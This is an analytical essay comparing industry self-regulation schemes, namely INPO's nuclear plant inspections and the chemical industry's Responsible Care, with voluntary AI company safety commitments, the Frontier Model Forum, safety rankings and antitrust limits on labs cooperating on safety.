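Firms sometimes try to improve their weakest competitors because the public may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry. American nuclear operators and chemical companies both set up safety schemes after disasters. The nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, whereas the chemical companies at first only promised to do better.

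### How nuclear operators check each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation that sets safety standards and inspects plants. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell report that every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, so the weakest firms were members too.

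Around 2010, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them worked for INPO permanently, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and also judged how its operators performed in a simulator. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

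The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and other companies might offer to lend staff. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5, the grade that leads to a shutdown, since the late 1980s.

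The nuclear insurer NEIL uses INPO's grades to set premiums. It also expects operators to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, so a utility that left INPO could lose its insurance.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped to remove top executives, but it did not fix the plant in the more than two years before the federal regulator stepped in. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, reported serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, an INPO panel condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

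### Whether INPO made plants safer

Rees treats INPO as a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of the organization. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, reports that the median American reactor could supply about 91 percent of its maximum output from 2007 to 2014. Ellis used to run INPO, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes MIT research from 1998 which concluded that INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns.

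It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to INPO, because the NRC also began to monitor plants more closely after Three Mile Island. Every utility joined INPO at almost the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) notes this problem for schemes in concentrated industries generally. Figures for the median reactor are also weak evidence about the worst one. The disappearance of the lowest grade is more relevant, but INPO awards the grades itself and keeps them confidential.

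INPO has not prevented every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes a task force's conclusion that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lax and asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

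### Promises without inspection

The American chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care scheme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how much a firm had to improve. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a firm could meet the pollution requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled anyone for poor performance when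 King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size and product. Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test had little power to detect an effect because few firms joined or left during the period, but neither test found evidence that the scheme had helped.

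Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during those years, so members could truthfully say they had improved a great deal. The association's recent figures also don't show whether members improved more than non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017 but gives no figure for non-members.

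Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised King and Lenox's method, partly for its poor data on each plant's production. In their own working paper, which covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they tried to correct for which firms chose to join and reached a similar conclusion. Members did not reduce their pollution per worker any faster than comparable non-members, and in several calculations, joining raised toxic air pollution per worker by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled about a year's progress.

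The scheme may have worked better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the scheme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched member plants to similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66. The larger estimate is also significant only at the 10 percent level.

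Before any adjustment, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers corrected for members being more dangerous to begin with. The larger estimate relies on a law that already required some firms to cut hazardous air pollutants. Those firms could join at lower cost, and the researchers assume that the legal requirement had no direct effect on accidents.

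Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* why accidents might fall when pollution did not. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, which saves the firm money on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and much of the pollution in the study was legal. If they are right, a voluntary scheme can prompt firms to do what is already in their interest, but little else.

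### Why a careless firm might join

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members from the start, even compared with plants of the same size that made similar products. King and Lenox explain this in two ways: dirty firms had the most to learn from others, and they had the most to gain from looking like everyone else. After an accident, a member could point to the scheme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this problem adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the least desirable members.

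Suppose a laggard gains $5 million a year in goodwill from joining a scheme but would have to spend $8 million a year to follow its rules. The table shows the firm's yearly gain or loss from each choice.

| Choice | No penalties | Expected penalty of $10 million for ignoring the rules | Same penalty, and staying out costs $4 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Join and follow the rules | −$3 million | −$3 million | −$3 million |
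| Join and ignore the rules | +$5 million | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Stay out | $0 | $0 | −$4 million |

If an industry program doesn't penalize members for breaking its rules, the laggard joins and ignores them. If it only penalizes members, the laggard stays out, which protects the members' reputation but leaves the laggard as dangerous as before. The laggard follows the rules only when it would also be penalized for staying out. Nuclear utilities, for example, would have trouble with their insurer if they stayed out of INPO.

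The expected penalty also depends on inspection, but inspection alone may change little. Responsible Care required outside certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, reports no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Certifying that a firm follows the codes can't make it cleaner if the codes let the firm choose its own targets.

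INPO's findings matter more because a regulator can act on them. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because its power to close a plant makes INPO's advice hard to ignore even when the NRC does nothing.

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to start a scheme but does not ensure that it works. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its scheme. The companies got some of the protection they wanted even though members were not cutting pollution any faster. Careful firms may therefore have had less reason to press the laggards.

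INPO's influence over new firms is uncertain. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though others have said they may join. An adviser to one of these start-ups said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its rules for small reactors. The NRC also plans fewer inspections of existing plants, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. If that culture depends on the threat of a strict regulator, the cuts could weaken it.

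### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limitations. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The median was 50 percent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' parameters from theft.

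These scores measure what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Apple signed only in July 2024, at least ten months after the others. Wang and colleagues found the promises so vague that two of the researchers, scoring separately, disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The study does not show that membership improved their conduct.

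A very small part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because companies got credit for one indicator, sharing information about risks, largely by belonging to the Forum. If all six members and one other company earned that point, leaving it out would narrow the gap only from about 34 to 32 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that Forum members differed from the other signatories from the start. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, the month they signed the commitments. They are large developers of highly capable models, the kind of company the commitments were written for. The ten signatories outside the Forum include companies such as Palantir that mostly don't develop models. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored just 36.7 percent, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

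Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so they could not tell whether any company had improved. A better test would compare how Amazon and Meta behaved before and after they joined the Forum in May 2024 with how similar companies that stayed out behaved over the same period.

### Who kept the Seoul pledge

The companies that signed up at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than most of those made to the White House. Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. Six other companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, had promised a framework but not published one.

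In June 2026, at least three of the four foreign firms in the Safety Index had no published framework. Two of the four, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never promised one, so at least one of the two firms that had pledged to publish a framework still had not done so. That framework was at least 16 months late, and the company had faced no formal penalty under the pledge.

The pledge probably did more for companies in the middle than for those at the top or bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days earlier. The other nine frameworks came later, so the deadline may have prompted some of them. But a company could keep its promise by publishing a weak framework, as Cohere did. Its framework scored 8 percent.

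### The Frontier Model Forum and its absent laggards

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and helps its members share information about risks. It does not inspect or grade its members the way INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants.

At the end of 2024, the Forum's members included the four companies that led the Safety Index in Summer 2026 and none of the five at the bottom. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted heavy polluters. The Forum's weakness is that laggards lose little by staying out. It could still help the bottom five if they read its reports, but it can't privately pressure their chief executives.

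| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Every two years, by staff and peers | Self-assessment | None |
| Cost of weak practice | Low grade, higher premiums, possible shutdown | Mild pressure from peers | Mild pressure from peers |
| Laggards inside | Yes, all operators belong | Yes, many | Few |
| Regulator behind it | Strong, and in regular contact | Separate from the codes | Weak and recent |

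Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that the Forum can learn from industry schemes in aviation and nuclear power. Ellis is more doubtful that other industries can copy INPO. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect, and one accident had threatened them all. AI labs compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would be much less willing to let a competitor's staff spend two weeks inside.

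AI labs sometimes respond to each other's accidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own test records without an inspector requiring it. But Anthropic is the highest-ranked lab in the Safety Index, and there is no public sign that the lowest-ranked labs did the same.

### Whether rankings move the lowest scorers

A public ranking can reach labs that refuse to join any industry commitment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. Wang and colleagues describe research by Kogen on a ranking of how technology and telecommunications companies treat their users' rights. Kogen's study drew on interviews at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the ranking was useful mainly because it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

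In the evidence on OSHA's press releases, the releases improved compliance only where unions were strong. A bad grade seems to change a firm's behavior only when someone with power over the firm cares about the grade. An AI lab that gives its models away has few paying customers to lose, and a Chinese lab's recruits and regulators may ignore a Western ranking.

So far, the Safety Index has not visibly raised the lowest scores. The five lowest-scoring companies in the Winter 2025 edition had lost an average of 0.24 points by the Summer 2026 edition. Chance alone might have raised their scores a little, because some of them had probably been unlucky the first time. But the two editions were only months apart, and nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without the Index.

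The ranking may have led Meta, the only one of the five firms to rise, to start answering the Index's survey, which is useful even if Meta's safety practice did not change. But despite the ranking, xAI stopped answering and DeepSeek never started.

A ranking that depends on surveys therefore has the least influence on the companies that most need to improve. To learn whether a ranking influences companies that don't answer surveys, an assessor has to use evidence they can't withhold, such as how often their released models comply with dangerous requests. If a company improves on a ranking's published tests but not on similar unpublished ones, it has probably worked more on its grade than on its safeguards.

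### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even with good motives. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not bid against each other on price because cheap work would endanger the public. An agreement among AI labs to delay new models could face the same objection, since customers would have to wait longer for better products.

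Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which includes Musk's xAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the subscribers consider the executives' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement.

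Companies can legally reach the same view separately and say so in public, so the subscribers will need to show that the leaders agreed on something. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, and Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

Most antitrust experts oppose a formal exemption but welcome guidance from regulators on what is allowed, judging by the answers the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026) collected in *AI & Antitrust*. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave similar guidance on computer security, announcing that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

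Guidance of that kind would help labs warn each other about a new attack or develop common tests. It would do less to improve a laggard, because the agreements that would press it hardest, such as a joint refusal to do business with it, are the hardest to defend in court. King and Lenox give antitrust law as one reason the chemical association put so little pressure on its members. INPO largely avoids the problem by leaving the harshest penalties to others. At Peach Bottom, for example, the other utilities helped expose the problems, but the NRC closed the plant.
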